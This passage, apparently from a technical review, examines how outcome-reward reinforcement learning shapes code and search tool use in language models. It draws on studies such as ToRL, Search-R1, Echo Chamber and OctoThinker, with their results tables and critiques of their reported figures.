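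Li and colleagues allowed only one call per response in ToRL's main runs, mainly to save time. A training step took 237 seconds with one call and 118 with none. A model with one call cannot repair a program and run it again, so the polynomial example described earlier must come from a run that allowed more. Allowing two calls raised the 1.5B model's average score by about two points.

Training with more calls has a clearer effect when the model can make more calls in testing. On AIME problems, a ZeroTIR model trained with eight calls beat one trained with two by more than ten points when both could make 16. With only one call allowed in testing, the model trained with eight could do slightly worse.

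Li and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever a response contained a program that failed to run. This did not improve accuracy. They suspect the penalty encouraged programs too simple to fail, and they left it out of the main runs.

Outcome reward alone was already improving ToRL's programs. As training went on, they failed less often and more often came before the final answer, where they could affect it. Before reinforcement learning, some of Qwen2.5-Math's responses include programs that only confirm an answer the model has already reached. So as the share of responses with code rose in ToRL, the purpose of the programs also changed, which a count of responses containing code would miss.

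### Search calls from base models

Search is a useful comparison because pretraining data contain a lot of Python but probably far fewer examples of the tags that mark a query to a search engine. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the prompt explained these tags and told the model that it could search as often as it liked if it lacked some knowledge. But the system allowed at most four searches, each returning three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A response earned a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the correct one.

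One example asks where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. Qwen2.5-7B trained without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The version trained with search looked up the fragrance, found that it was by Britney Spears, and looked up her birthplace, McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for McComb's location, although it already had the answer. Jin and colleagues interpret the last search as self-verification, but it may just have been unnecessary, because the model wrote that it still needed to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi was.

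The models were trained on two question sets and tested on seven. The scores below are average exact-match accuracy for base models trained with PPO.

| Starting model | Trained without search | Trained with search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.229 | 0.303 (0.292 in the main results) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.276 | 0.431 (0.373 in the main results) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.357 | 0.479 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.251 | 0.305 |

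The paper reports two scores for each of the 3B and 7B Qwen models, apparently for the same configuration, and the score in the appendix is higher than the one in the main results. Training with search helps whichever score is used, but the gain at 7B is 0.097 with one and 0.155 with the other.

Llama-3.2-3B is the only non-Qwen base model in these studies that learned to use a tool from an outcome reward. Its gain of 0.054 is slightly smaller than Qwen2.5-3B's. IRCoT, a prompting method that alternates reasoning and retrieval without any training, scored 0.301 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama. Reinforcement learning brought the base model to about the same level.

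Jin and colleagues also tracked response length in the Llama run while training on one set of questions. For about 100 steps, responses grew shorter as the model dropped filler text, and reward rose only slightly. Between steps 100 and 130, both length and reward climbed quickly, which they attribute to the model learning to call the search engine and receiving passages in return. A slow start followed by a rapid rise fits a behaviour that is rare at first but earns high reward. But this evidence is indirect, since length is only a proxy for the number of searches.

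Success with Llama also depended on which text was included in the training update. Jin and colleagues normally excluded retrieved passages, which the model did not write. When they included them, the score of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.305 to 0.147, well below the score of the model trained without search. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell less, from 0.431 to 0.343. In ToRL, Li and colleagues likewise excluded the interpreter's output from the update.

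### Base and instruction-tuned starting models

If a model needs earlier demonstrations or instructions to learn tool use, an instruction-tuned model should do better than its base version. The results for search are mixed. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at three sizes. They tried rewarding the outcome alone and rewarding both the outcome and use of the required format, including the tags that call the search engine.

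| Size and algorithm | Base, outcome only | Instruct, outcome only | Base, with format | Instruct, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.389 | 0.334 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.312 | 0.336 | 0.382 | 0.319 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.431 | 0.385 | 0.434 | 0.370 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.350 | 0.396 | 0.420 | 0.378 |
| 14B, PPO | 0.479 | 0.433 | 0.459 | 0.456 |
| 14B, GRPO | 0.462 | 0.446 | 0.491 | 0.471 |

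With the outcome reward alone, the instruction-tuned version scored higher at 3B and the base version scored higher at 14B, while at 7B the result depended on the algorithm. With the format reward added, the base version scored higher in all six comparisons. The smallest base model gained most, and under PPO its score rose by 0.086, more than search had added.

These results suggest that the small base models were less able to call the search engine in the right form than to use what it returned. Instruction tuning supplies some of the missing skill by teaching a model to follow directions. A reward for format can supply it too, but the claim that tool use emerges depends on training with only an outcome reward.

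The differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. The 7B base model has scores of 0.373 and 0.431 in *Search-R1*, while its instruction-tuned counterpart scored about 0.385 in both papers, so the base model is ahead on only one of its two scores. The training curves in *Search-R1* are more consistent. Instruction-tuned models start higher and learn faster, and base models mostly catch up.

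In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison at 7B and 32B, using GRPO and 19,938 training questions that each require several facts. Their base models received a prompt with a worked example of the search format, and the instruction-tuned models received similar instructions as a system prompt. The reward was the answer's overlap with the correct one, or 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

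| Exact matches | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 40.57% | 44.67% | 21.68% | 43.20% |
| 7B Instruct | 43.52% | 47.59% | 22.30% | 42.40% |
| 32B base | 42.77% | 38.52% | 26.40% | 54.40% |
| 32B Instruct | 46.73% | 44.90% | 26.40% | 56.80% |

The 7B base model beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on Bamboogle, though by only one question out of 125, and the 32B models tied on MuSiQue, so the advantage of instruction-tuned models is less consistent across benchmarks and sizes than the paper describes. The largest gap is 6.4 points. Search calls per response grew throughout training for both kinds of model, so the growth did not require instruction tuning.

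#### A reasoning model that hardly searched

A model that reasons well can still be a poor starting point for learning to search. Jin, Yoon and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It made few search calls early in training, so there were few successful responses with search to reinforce. Under PPO it slowly learned to search and reached an average of 0.344, compared with 0.434 for Qwen2.5-7B. Under GRPO its training collapsed, and it ended at 0.100.

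The paper attributes the result to the reasoning model's weaker instruction following, which made it slow to learn the search format. Whatever the cause, the run supports the view that how often a model shows a behaviour before reinforcement learning matters separately from its general ability. The added reasoning training was meant to improve problem solving, but it made the model less likely to use a tool.

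### Larger models

A tool can add less to a model that already solves most problems without it. In the ZeroTIR experiments, the benefit was largest at 7B.

| Parameters | Average without tool | Average with tool | MATH-500 without tool | MATH-500 with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10.6% | 17.2% | 55.8% | 62.6% |
| 7B | 18.9% | 31.0% | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| 32B | 35.9% | 38.2% | 90.6% | 89.4% |

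On average across MATH-500 and six sets of competition problems, the interpreter added 6.6 points for the 1.5B model, 12.1 for the 7B and 2.3 for the 32B. On MATH-500 alone, it helped only the smallest model.

The 32B comparison is the weakest because the models with and without the tool were trained with different algorithms and on different questions. The gain is about five more problems solved on short competition exams. Another 32B run scored 39.3% when limited to at most two calls in testing, and one with that limit in both training and testing scored 34.2%, below the model without tools. The researchers call the relationship between training, tool use and accuracy a "scaling law", but acknowledge that they have not determined its mathematical form. Three sizes of one model family are too few to establish a scaling law.

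ToRL's results at two model sizes fit the first part of this pattern. On AIME 2024, adding an interpreter to reinforcement learning raised the score by up to 12 points at 1.5B and 14 at 7B, or about four problems each. ToRL misstates the 7B model's average as 62.1%, when the five scores in the same row average 56.1%. The model's advantage over Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with an interpreter is therefore 8.7 points, not the reported 14.7.

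For search, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters using GRPO and the combined outcome and format reward. Larger models earned higher rewards in training and scored better on Bamboogle, but the gains shrank with each increase in size. They suggest that a model with a search engine depends less on facts stored in its parameters, and storing more facts is one of the main advantages of a larger model.

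Most of the slowdown probably comes between 14B and 32B. In their separate comparison of rewards, base models trained with GRPO and the format reward scored 0.307 on Bamboogle at 3B, 0.411 at 7B and 0.516 at 14B, a gain of about 0.10 at each step. This estimate assumes that the series followed the same path. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so each question changes the score by 0.008.

Search does not become less useful over the same range. In *Search-R1*, it added about 0.07 at 3B, between 0.10 and 0.16 at 7B, and 0.12 at 14B. *ReSearch* suggests one way size might delay the adoption of search. The 32B models wrote long responses at first, then shorter ones, then longer ones again as they searched more. Chen and colleagues think the larger models initially relied on their own knowledge. A model that often knows the answer gains less reward from searching. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the trained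 32B base model did worse than the 7B one.

### A search engine that returns random passages

The experiment that comes closest to a control changes the tool and keeps the reward correct. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with four search engines. One returned random passages whatever the query. Another was BM25, an older method that matches words. The other two were a fast approximate version and a slower exact version of E5, which matches meaning. Recall measures how often a search returned the information the question needed.

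| Search engine during training | Recall | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 |

The model quickly learned to avoid searching when search returned random passages. It made more and more calls with BM25, apparently to make up for poor results, and settled on a moderate number with E5.

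This is good evidence that a correct reward adjusts tool use to how useful the tool is. The prompt, the starting model and its initial tendency to search were presumably the same in all four runs, so they alone cannot explain why search calls disappeared in one run and multiplied in another. A random reward could have produced this pattern only by chance.

The result is weaker evidence of where the ability to search came from. The model must have made some search calls at the start, or it could not have learned to stop. Learning to stop is also easier than learning to search well, since the model only has to make a behaviour less frequent. The model trained with useless search scored 0.241, a little below the 0.276 that the same base model reached in *Search-R1* when trained without search. Early training on misleading passages may have lowered its score.

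### Model families other than Qwen

Two of the six studies started from a model outside the Qwen family, and only one of them trained a non-Qwen base model with an outcome reward.

| Study | Tool | Qwen starting models | Other starting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *ToRL* | Python | Qwen2.5-Math base | None |
| *Agent RL Scaling Law* | Python | Qwen2.5 base | None |
| Wang and colleagues, on AutoCode | Python | Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 base models | DeepSeekMath-Instruct-7B |
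| Jin and colleagues, *Search-R1* | Search | Qwen2.5 base and Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B base and Instruct |
| Jin and colleagues, on design choices | Search | Qwen2.5 base and Instruct, one reasoning model | None |
| Chen and colleagues, *ReSearch* | Search | Qwen2.5 base and Instruct | None |

The DeepSeekMath run does not replicate ToRL because its starting model had already been instruction-tuned with tool examples, and AutoCode's guided sampling replaced ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 63.3%. This shows that the method can improve code use in another model family, but it does not show whether code use emerges from a base model.

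None of these studies replicates the executed-code result on a base model from another family. This matters because some models from other families, such as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B, wrote no Python on MATH-500. An interpreter might make code useful to them, but only if they write code for it to run. Training Llama or OLMo base models with ToRL's prompt would show whether asking for programs is enough to make them write code. Published runs of this kind on the base versions of Olmo 3, Gemma, Mistral or Qwen3 are still hard to find in 2026.

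For search, the evidence outside Qwen comes from one team and one model size. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with search works more broadly across model families than reinforcement learning for mathematics does. The Llama base model gives limited support for this, scoring 0.324 under GRPO and 0.305 under PPO. But the reward of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct collapsed under GRPO, and it scored 0.263, below the 0.294 of the version trained without search. Under PPO, it scored 0.322.

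The published failures are mostly side results, such as a baseline whose code use stayed under 5%, a 1.5B model that ignored its two interpreter calls, and a reasoning model that did not search. Researchers who fail to get tool use from a base model have less reason to publish than those who succeed. The success rate in these six studies therefore probably overstates how often the method works, especially for base models that rarely use tools at the start.

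## Experiments with known pretraining data

The tool studies cannot show what caused a model's habit of using tools, because most of them started from Qwen models, whose training data Alibaba has not disclosed. Comparing Qwen with Llama does not isolate the effect of the data, since the two families also differ in their tokenizers and training schedules. Showing that one part of the data caused the habit would require removing it, repeating the pretraining, and then repeating the reinforcement learning. Only Alibaba could do this with Qwen, and it would be expensive.

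A university group can afford to pretrain several small models from scratch, changing one dataset and keeping the rest the same. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) did this at Harvard in *Echo Chamber*, using models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters.

### Three sets of solutions with recognisable formats

Almost all the training mixtures contained two large collections of mathematical documents. Zhao and colleagues then added one or more sets of questions with worked solutions, sometimes repeating a set several times.

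| Set | Size | Solutions | Solutions written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Python | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python | Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Prose | Llama3.1-405B-Instruct |

All three sets are based on the training questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The two OpenMathInstruct sets also draw on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that includes MATH-500. After pretraining, the researchers trained each model on GSM8K questions with an outcome reward, mostly using PPO.

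A text search shows which dataset a response imitates, because TinyGSM programs always define a function with the same name and OpenMathInstruct1 puts its code between distinctive tags. The researchers counted all other responses as prose, which would include those that never reach an answer.

These experiments fall between code reasoning and executed tool use. A TinyGSM solution is a function that returns a result, and the grading program runs it to get the answer. The model does not need to predict the output, but it never sees it either, so it cannot repair a program that fails.

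OpenMathInstruct1, which is public, also contains the kind of text that Shao and colleagues suspect is in Qwen's corpus. Its sample solution begins "Let's solve this problem using Python code", almost the same sentence that they used to force models to write programs. The format also includes a block for the program's output and a boxed final answer.

### One format takes over

When Zhao and colleagues pretrained the 150M model on all three sets, it wrote in a mixture of formats. During the first pass through the GSM8K questions, it switched to writing only in the TinyGSM format and made most of its gain in accuracy at the same time. One format also came to dominate with the other pretraining mixtures, but which one depended on the data and the size of the model.

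| Parameters | Solution sets in pretraining | Format after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 150M | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150M | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | TinyGSM |
| 150M | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 150M | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM |
| 150M | All three | TinyGSM |
| 1B | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | OpenMathInstruct1 |
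| 1B | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | Prose |
| 1B | All three | Prose |

With four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the 150M model initially wrote 62% of its responses in that dataset's format and 28% in TinyGSM's. It still ended up using TinyGSM's format, in which its programs were correct more often. This fits the rule from the two-strategy gradient that the more accurate strategy comes to dominate.

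The run with eight copies is an exception. The model started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but it ended up answering in the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Its final accuracy was lower than in the run with four copies, and it fell further near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning. They got the same two outcomes with GRPO, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Under GRPO, the accuracy of the model with eight copies collapsed and did not recover.

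One possible explanation is that the reward and accuracy figures come from different questions. The researchers measured accuracy on GSM8K's test questions, but the model earned its rewards on the training questions, the same questions that the OpenMathInstruct1 solutions answer. After eight passes over those solutions, the model may have learned them unusually well. The OpenMathInstruct1 format would then have earned more reward in training while doing worse on new questions, which would also explain the drop in test accuracy. Each format's accuracy on the training questions would test this explanation, but Zhao and colleagues did not publish it.

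So the better strategy usually wins, but a comparison on a test set before training can point to the wrong one.

### The larger model prefers prose

On the mixture of all three sets, the 150M model ended up using Python and the 1B model prose. At the start, the 1B model had written prose less often than either kind of code, and its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate than its prose answers, so neither the starting shares nor the starting accuracies predicted the outcome.

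Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model is better able to solve problems in natural language, while the smaller one relies on the simpler TinyGSM programs. The larger model's prose solutions probably improved faster than its code during training and overtook it, as seems to have happened in Qwen2.5-Math-7B under a correctness reward. When the mixture contained only the two code sets, the 1B model settled on OpenMathInstruct1's code, so it needed some prose solutions to learn from.

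Running the code does not always make code the better strategy. The grading program ran every program here, so the model could not invent a wrong output, and prose still won at 1B. The arithmetic in GSM8K is easy, so an interpreter adds little. ZeroTIR's results fit this, since on MATH-500 the interpreter helped only the smallest model. Two model sizes are not enough to show at what size the switch to prose happens, or whether it would happen on harder problems.

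### What the reward removes and what it refines

Zhao and colleagues also measured pass@64 and majority@64, which is the share of problems on which the most common of 64 answers is correct. In the 150M model trained on all three sets, majority@64 rose by about five points and pass@64 fell slightly by the end. The model gave the right answer more consistently, but it stopped solving a few problems that it had previously solved only occasionally.

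A stronger KL penalty prevented some of this. PPO can reduce the reward by this penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from their values before training. When Zhao and colleagues made the penalty ten times as large, the model still preferred TinyGSM but kept writing some answers in prose. Its first-attempt accuracy was about the same, and pass@64 stayed stable. Removing the penalty gave much the same results as the default setting. With GRPO, the larger penalty did not stop the model from converging on TinyGSM, perhaps because the software applied it in a different place.

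Losing the other formats cannot fully explain why pass@64 stops improving. In mixtures where TinyGSM was the only solution set, reinforcement learning raised majority@64 by 5 to 10 points but left pass@64 roughly unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the amount of data in one format, using mixtures with one, two, four or eight copies of TinyGSM. The model trained on eight copies had both the highest final accuracy and the largest gain from reinforcement learning, with PPO taking it to almost 60% on GSM8K. Expert Iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the base model on its own correct answers, left the same model below 45% after three rounds and only slightly changed the formats that other models used.

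Reinforcement learning also made the programs more uniform. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM followed that dataset's conventions more closely after it, such as copying the question into the top of the program and always using the same kind of quotation marks around it. The choice of quotation mark does not affect the number a program returns. The habit may have spread because it appeared in programs that were better in other ways, or because training tends to amplify whatever is already common. A run with random rewards would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues did not include one.

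#### Transfer to harder problems

After training with GSM8K questions, the 1B models also improved on MATH-500.

| Solution sets in pretraining | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% | 4.8 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | 8.6% | 12.6% | 4.0 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% | 10.2 |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% | 10.4 |

Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM raised the score by 28.6 points before reinforcement learning, nearly three times as much as reinforcement learning then added. It also doubled the gain from reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger gains from reinforcement learning to both OpenMathInstruct sets, because both contain problems like those in MATH. But the model with four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 gained less than the one with TinyGSM alone.

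Pass@64 rose on harder problems, unlike on GSM8K. On AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, it rose from about 26% to about 37% for the models with OpenMathInstruct2, although older AIME problems may overlap with MATH. The gains on the 2022–2024 problems are not reliable, because one table gives a pass@64 of 0% and another gives 10% for the same model before reinforcement learning.

### How much exposure a skill needs

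*Echo Chamber* shows how the reward determines which of the formats a model already knows it will use. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied what a model must already have been trained on for RL to extend its skills. They trained a Qwen2.5-style model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems.

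Each problem starts as a network of quantities linked by arithmetic operations, which the software turns into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. In one story about schools in three cities, the question is how many public high schools Evervale City has. Calling that number x and working through the other counts gives 2x + 18 = 22, so x is 2. The number of operations, from 2 to 20, sets the difficulty. Because the correct steps are known, the researchers counted a response as correct only if all its steps and its answer were right.

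The study covers the skills a model needs before the choice between code and prose matters, but not the choice itself, because all the solutions have the same written format.

In the first experiment, the pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. Training with GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42% (probably percentage points) on problems the model had rarely or never solved. Training on easier problems, or on problems with 17 to 20 operations, barely changed the reward. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved the model's first attempts but not pass@128.

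The second experiment is closer to the question of tool use. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on one story setting at every difficulty and gave them a small amount of a second setting. They then tested how much of the second setting the models needed before GRPO could teach them to solve hard problems in that setting.

| Second setting in pretraining | Share of GRPO problems in the second setting | Result in the second setting |
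|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Fails |
| 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | Fails |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Succeeds, even with 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations only | 0–1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 10% | Pass@128 up more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, all difficulties | 0% | Substantial transfer |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that about 1% of the corpus is enough for reinforcement learning to work with. But 1% of their 10 billion tokens is 100 million, which is a small proportion but still a lot of text. Because the study used only one corpus size, it cannot show whether the model needs a certain proportion or a certain number of tokens. The difference matters for real models, because 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 15 billion tokens, a smaller proportion than in the study but 150 times the amount.

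The last row shows that the content of the examples also matters. A tenth of a percent was enough when the examples covered all difficulties, even though reinforcement learning included no problems in that setting, but the same proportion of two-operation problems was not enough even when half the training problems used the setting. By analogy, a few complete solutions that combine mathematics and Python might prepare a model better than many fragments, but nobody has tested this with code.

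More pretraining on harder problems does not always increase the gain from reinforcement learning. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harder problems in pretraining and then used the same GRPO training. Models that had seen more of these problems finished with higher scores, but the gain from reinforcement learning was largest when the share was 20%, reaching over 22 points on the hardest problems. Above that share, pretraining had already given the models much of the ability that reinforcement learning could have added. The TinyGSM models gained more with every increase in data, perhaps because they were still far from the level at which the gain starts to shrink.

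### Adding mid-training on a fixed budget

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways to divide computing power between mid-training and reinforcement learning. They converted the cost of GRPO into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

cost = 5/3 × questions × responses per question × tokens per response

With 102,400 questions, six responses to each and 2,048 tokens per response, the total is about 2.1 billion tokens. The researchers tried mid-training alone, GRPO alone and three mixtures. Most of the training problems had 11 to 14 operations.

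On problems with 15 to 20 operations, harder than any in training, combining mid-training with GRPO beat GRPO alone by 10.8%. Spending 20% of the budget on GRPO gave the best first-attempt results on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% gave the best on the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that mid-training supplies the skills and GRPO extends them.

The advantage over GRPO alone does not hold for every measure and budget. The main text compares 100 steps of GRPO with 1 billion tokens of mid-training, but by the paper's formula those steps are equivalent to 2.1 billion tokens. In an appendix that compares equal budgets from about 1 to 20 billion tokens, a mixture always gave the best first attempts on the hardest problems, but GRPO alone had the best pass@128 on them at 8.4 billion tokens and above. Mid-training therefore seems most useful when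 computing power is scarce or when the first answer has to be right.

In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the reward so that it also depended on whether the steps were correct. Compared with an outcome reward alone, this raised first-attempt accuracy on the hardest problems by 4 to 5 points and reduced structural errors.

### Larger models and new designs in 2026

*Echo Chamber* and the study by Zhang and colleagues used models of at most 1 billion parameters, and their training problems were mostly school mathematics. The models could not run a program and read the result, so both studies provide evidence about how pretraining shapes habits in general and apply to executed tool use only by analogy. Researchers scaled up parts of the design in 2026, but studies that combine known pretraining data with a working interpreter are hard to find.

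Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), also at Harvard, extended this work most directly in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens of the Allen Institute's open data, about a fifth of it mathematics, and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved during pretraining. GRPO raised the GSM8K accuracy of a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining from about 2% to about 18%, although with some random seeds the early checkpoints did not improve.

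The gains from GRPO were smaller on competition mathematics, so Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same data, started out better but gained no more from GRPO than the 1B model. A 1B model trained on another 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, gained substantially more. The researchers conclude that targeted data matters more than model size. They did not train a model on an extra 10 billion ordinary tokens, so part of the effect may come from having more data of any kind. They also measured accuracy but did not trace formats, so the study does not show whether the 4B model shares the 1B model's preference for prose.

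They also found that GRPO applied directly to a base model raised both first-attempt accuracy and pass@32, while GRPO after instruction tuning raised first-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@32. Pass@64 fell in *Echo Chamber*, but Zhao and colleagues had mixed millions of worked solutions into pretraining, so their base models may have behaved more like instruction-tuned ones.

#### Choosing a strategy for each problem

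Convergence on one format may result partly from the questions. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used instruction tuning to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles written in made-up symbols. One works forward through the steps, which suits puzzles that ask for a result, and the other works backward from the result, which suits puzzles that ask for the starting number.

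Models that knew only one method reached about 50% or 60% on harder puzzles after GRPO and then stopped improving. A model that had seen both methods, assigned to puzzles at random, reached at least 95% because it learned which method suited which puzzle. When 90% of the training puzzles asked for a result, about 90% of the responses used the forward method. Similarly, a rising share of responses that use code could mean that the training set contains many problems that suit code, which a single share for a whole benchmark would not show.

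Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods appear during reinforcement learning. The made-up symbols limit how much the model can draw on its earlier training, but Qwen's pretraining data remain unknown.

#### Missing skills and new shortcuts

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) uses supervised training to teach small Qwen and Gemma models one or both of the skills that a task requires, to test what happens when a skill is missing. In all three models tested, the versions taught only one skill solved nothing before or after GRPO. As with the counts of Python use, however, a behaviour measured at zero may still occur rarely. The Gemma model solved no held-out problems in 64 attempts at each, but according to its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before GRPO.

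The strongest evidence that a reward can produce new behavior comes from an experiment whose pretraining data are completely known. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on strings of letters that it could expand or shorten by fixed rules. For example, if one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Pretraining contained only single steps like these. The researchers then used GRPO to reward the model for reaching the right final letter within 256 tokens, a limit too short for solving the harder problems one step at a time.

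The model learned to go straight from "bae" to "a", and it found and reused many other valid shortcuts. These shortcuts were not in the pretraining data, so the reward did more than select among complete strategies the model had already seen. Before GRPO, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, it solved some of them within 16 attempts.

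The shortcuts still depended on pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often one shortening step followed another in the data. When such chains were rare, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. A model trained on data with as many shortening steps as a successful run but fewer chains did little better, so whether the steps appeared in sequence mattered more than how many there were. By analogy, this supports the earlier suggestion that a base model needs training data in which maths questions and programs appear side by side.

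## How mid-training changes the response to reinforcement learning

Pretraining takes so much compute that researchers who pretrain models from scratch for an experiment have to keep them small. Mid-training lets them experiment on models of ordinary size with less compute. They can continue training an existing base model on data they choose, then run the same reinforcement learning with and without that extra stage. The original pretraining data may be secret, but they are the same for both models.

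### Llama and Qwen under the same training

Wang and colleagues ran this test in *OctoThinker*. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same GRPO settings and competition problems, drawing 16 responses per question of up to 4,096 tokens each. The prompt contained little more than the question and the word "Answer".

Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer during training, and its scores rose on both easy and hard benchmarks. Llama's responses soon reached the 4,096-token limit, typically opening with the box for the final answer and then repeating text. Llama's scores rose only slightly, and on GSM8K they fell.

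An outcome reward does little to discourage this pattern, because it ignores the thousands of repeated tokens after the answer. If most responses begin with an answer, the reward also has few worked solutions to reinforce. Yet the same base model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to call a search engine in *Search-R1*, where the prompt explained how to search. It can therefore learn from an outcome reward, and its failure on mathematics may come from how it responds to a question without instructions.

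### Changing one part of the data at a time

Wang and colleagues then mid-trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens, varied the mixture, and repeated the reinforcement learning each time.

| Mid-training mixture | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| FineMath-4plus, a corpus of mathematical web pages | Marginal gain, and responses still ran to the limit |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro, another such corpus | Large gain |
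| 90% web pages, 10% short worked solutions | No better than web pages alone |
| 90% web pages, 10% long worked solutions | Large gain, but with sudden drops in score |
| 89% web pages, 10% short solutions, 1% instruction data | Better than without instruction data after 200 steps |
| 89% web pages, 10% long solutions, 1% instruction data | Better after 150 steps, but scores still declined later |

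Both web corpora raised the base model's scores by similar amounts, with MegaMath-Web-Pro slightly ahead, and the large gap appeared only after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues attribute it to data quality. Their own larger corpus, MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, worked about as well as MegaMath-Web-Pro. To build it, they used a classifier to select web pages that looked useful for studying mathematics, then had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite them. The benefit they attribute to quality may therefore come partly from the orderly style of an instruction-tuned model, in addition to better mathematics.

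The long worked solutions include passages where the writer checks a step, finds a mistake and goes back. These solutions helped most but also caused the most trouble, because response lengths rose sharply and scores then fell. Adding instruction data did not fix this, so Wang and colleagues also changed the reinforcement learning. They used a longer prompt that told the model to reason first and put its answer in a box, and they raised the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. With both changes, training stayed stable for 400 steps. The benefit of the data therefore depended partly on the prompt and the length limit.

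Instruction data made up only 1% of the 20 billion tokens, or 200 million. Its effect on the short solutions fits the evidence Tu and colleagues cite for a 1% share. The instruction data may have taught the model to treat a question as something to answer, which would make it easier for the model to draw on the solutions in its training data.

#### The token budget

Wang and colleagues mid-trained the model on 100 billion tokens of their larger corpus and ran reinforcement learning on checkpoints taken after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens. Each increase in mid-training data improved the result after reinforcement learning. The 70- and 100-billion checkpoints had scored about the same before reinforcement learning, so a base model's benchmark score can miss differences that affect how well it responds to reinforcement learning.

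However, the comparison mixes the effect of more mid-training with that of a lower learning rate. The learning rate fell gradually over the run, so the earlier checkpoints were saved while it was still higher. A model that stopped at 20 billion tokens with its own complete schedule might have done better.

### A recipe that brings Llama level with Qwen

The final recipe has two stages. In the first, the model trains on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. The mixture is 72.5% mathematical web pages, 10% general web pages, 5% question-and-answer pairs, and 12.5% data labelled as code. In the second stage, the model trains on 20 billion tokens while the learning rate falls to a tenth of its starting value. Wang and colleagues made three versions of the second stage, with long worked solutions, short ones, or both.

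| 3B model, before reinforcement learning | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4% |
| After the first stage | 22.4% |
| After the second stage, long solutions | 25.8% |
| After the second stage, both kinds | 30.8% |
| After the second stage, short solutions | 31.4% |

The version with long solutions had the lowest MATH-500 score of the three before reinforcement learning but gained the most from it, performing about as well as Qwen2.5-3B afterward. The other two were slightly behind, especially on hard problems.

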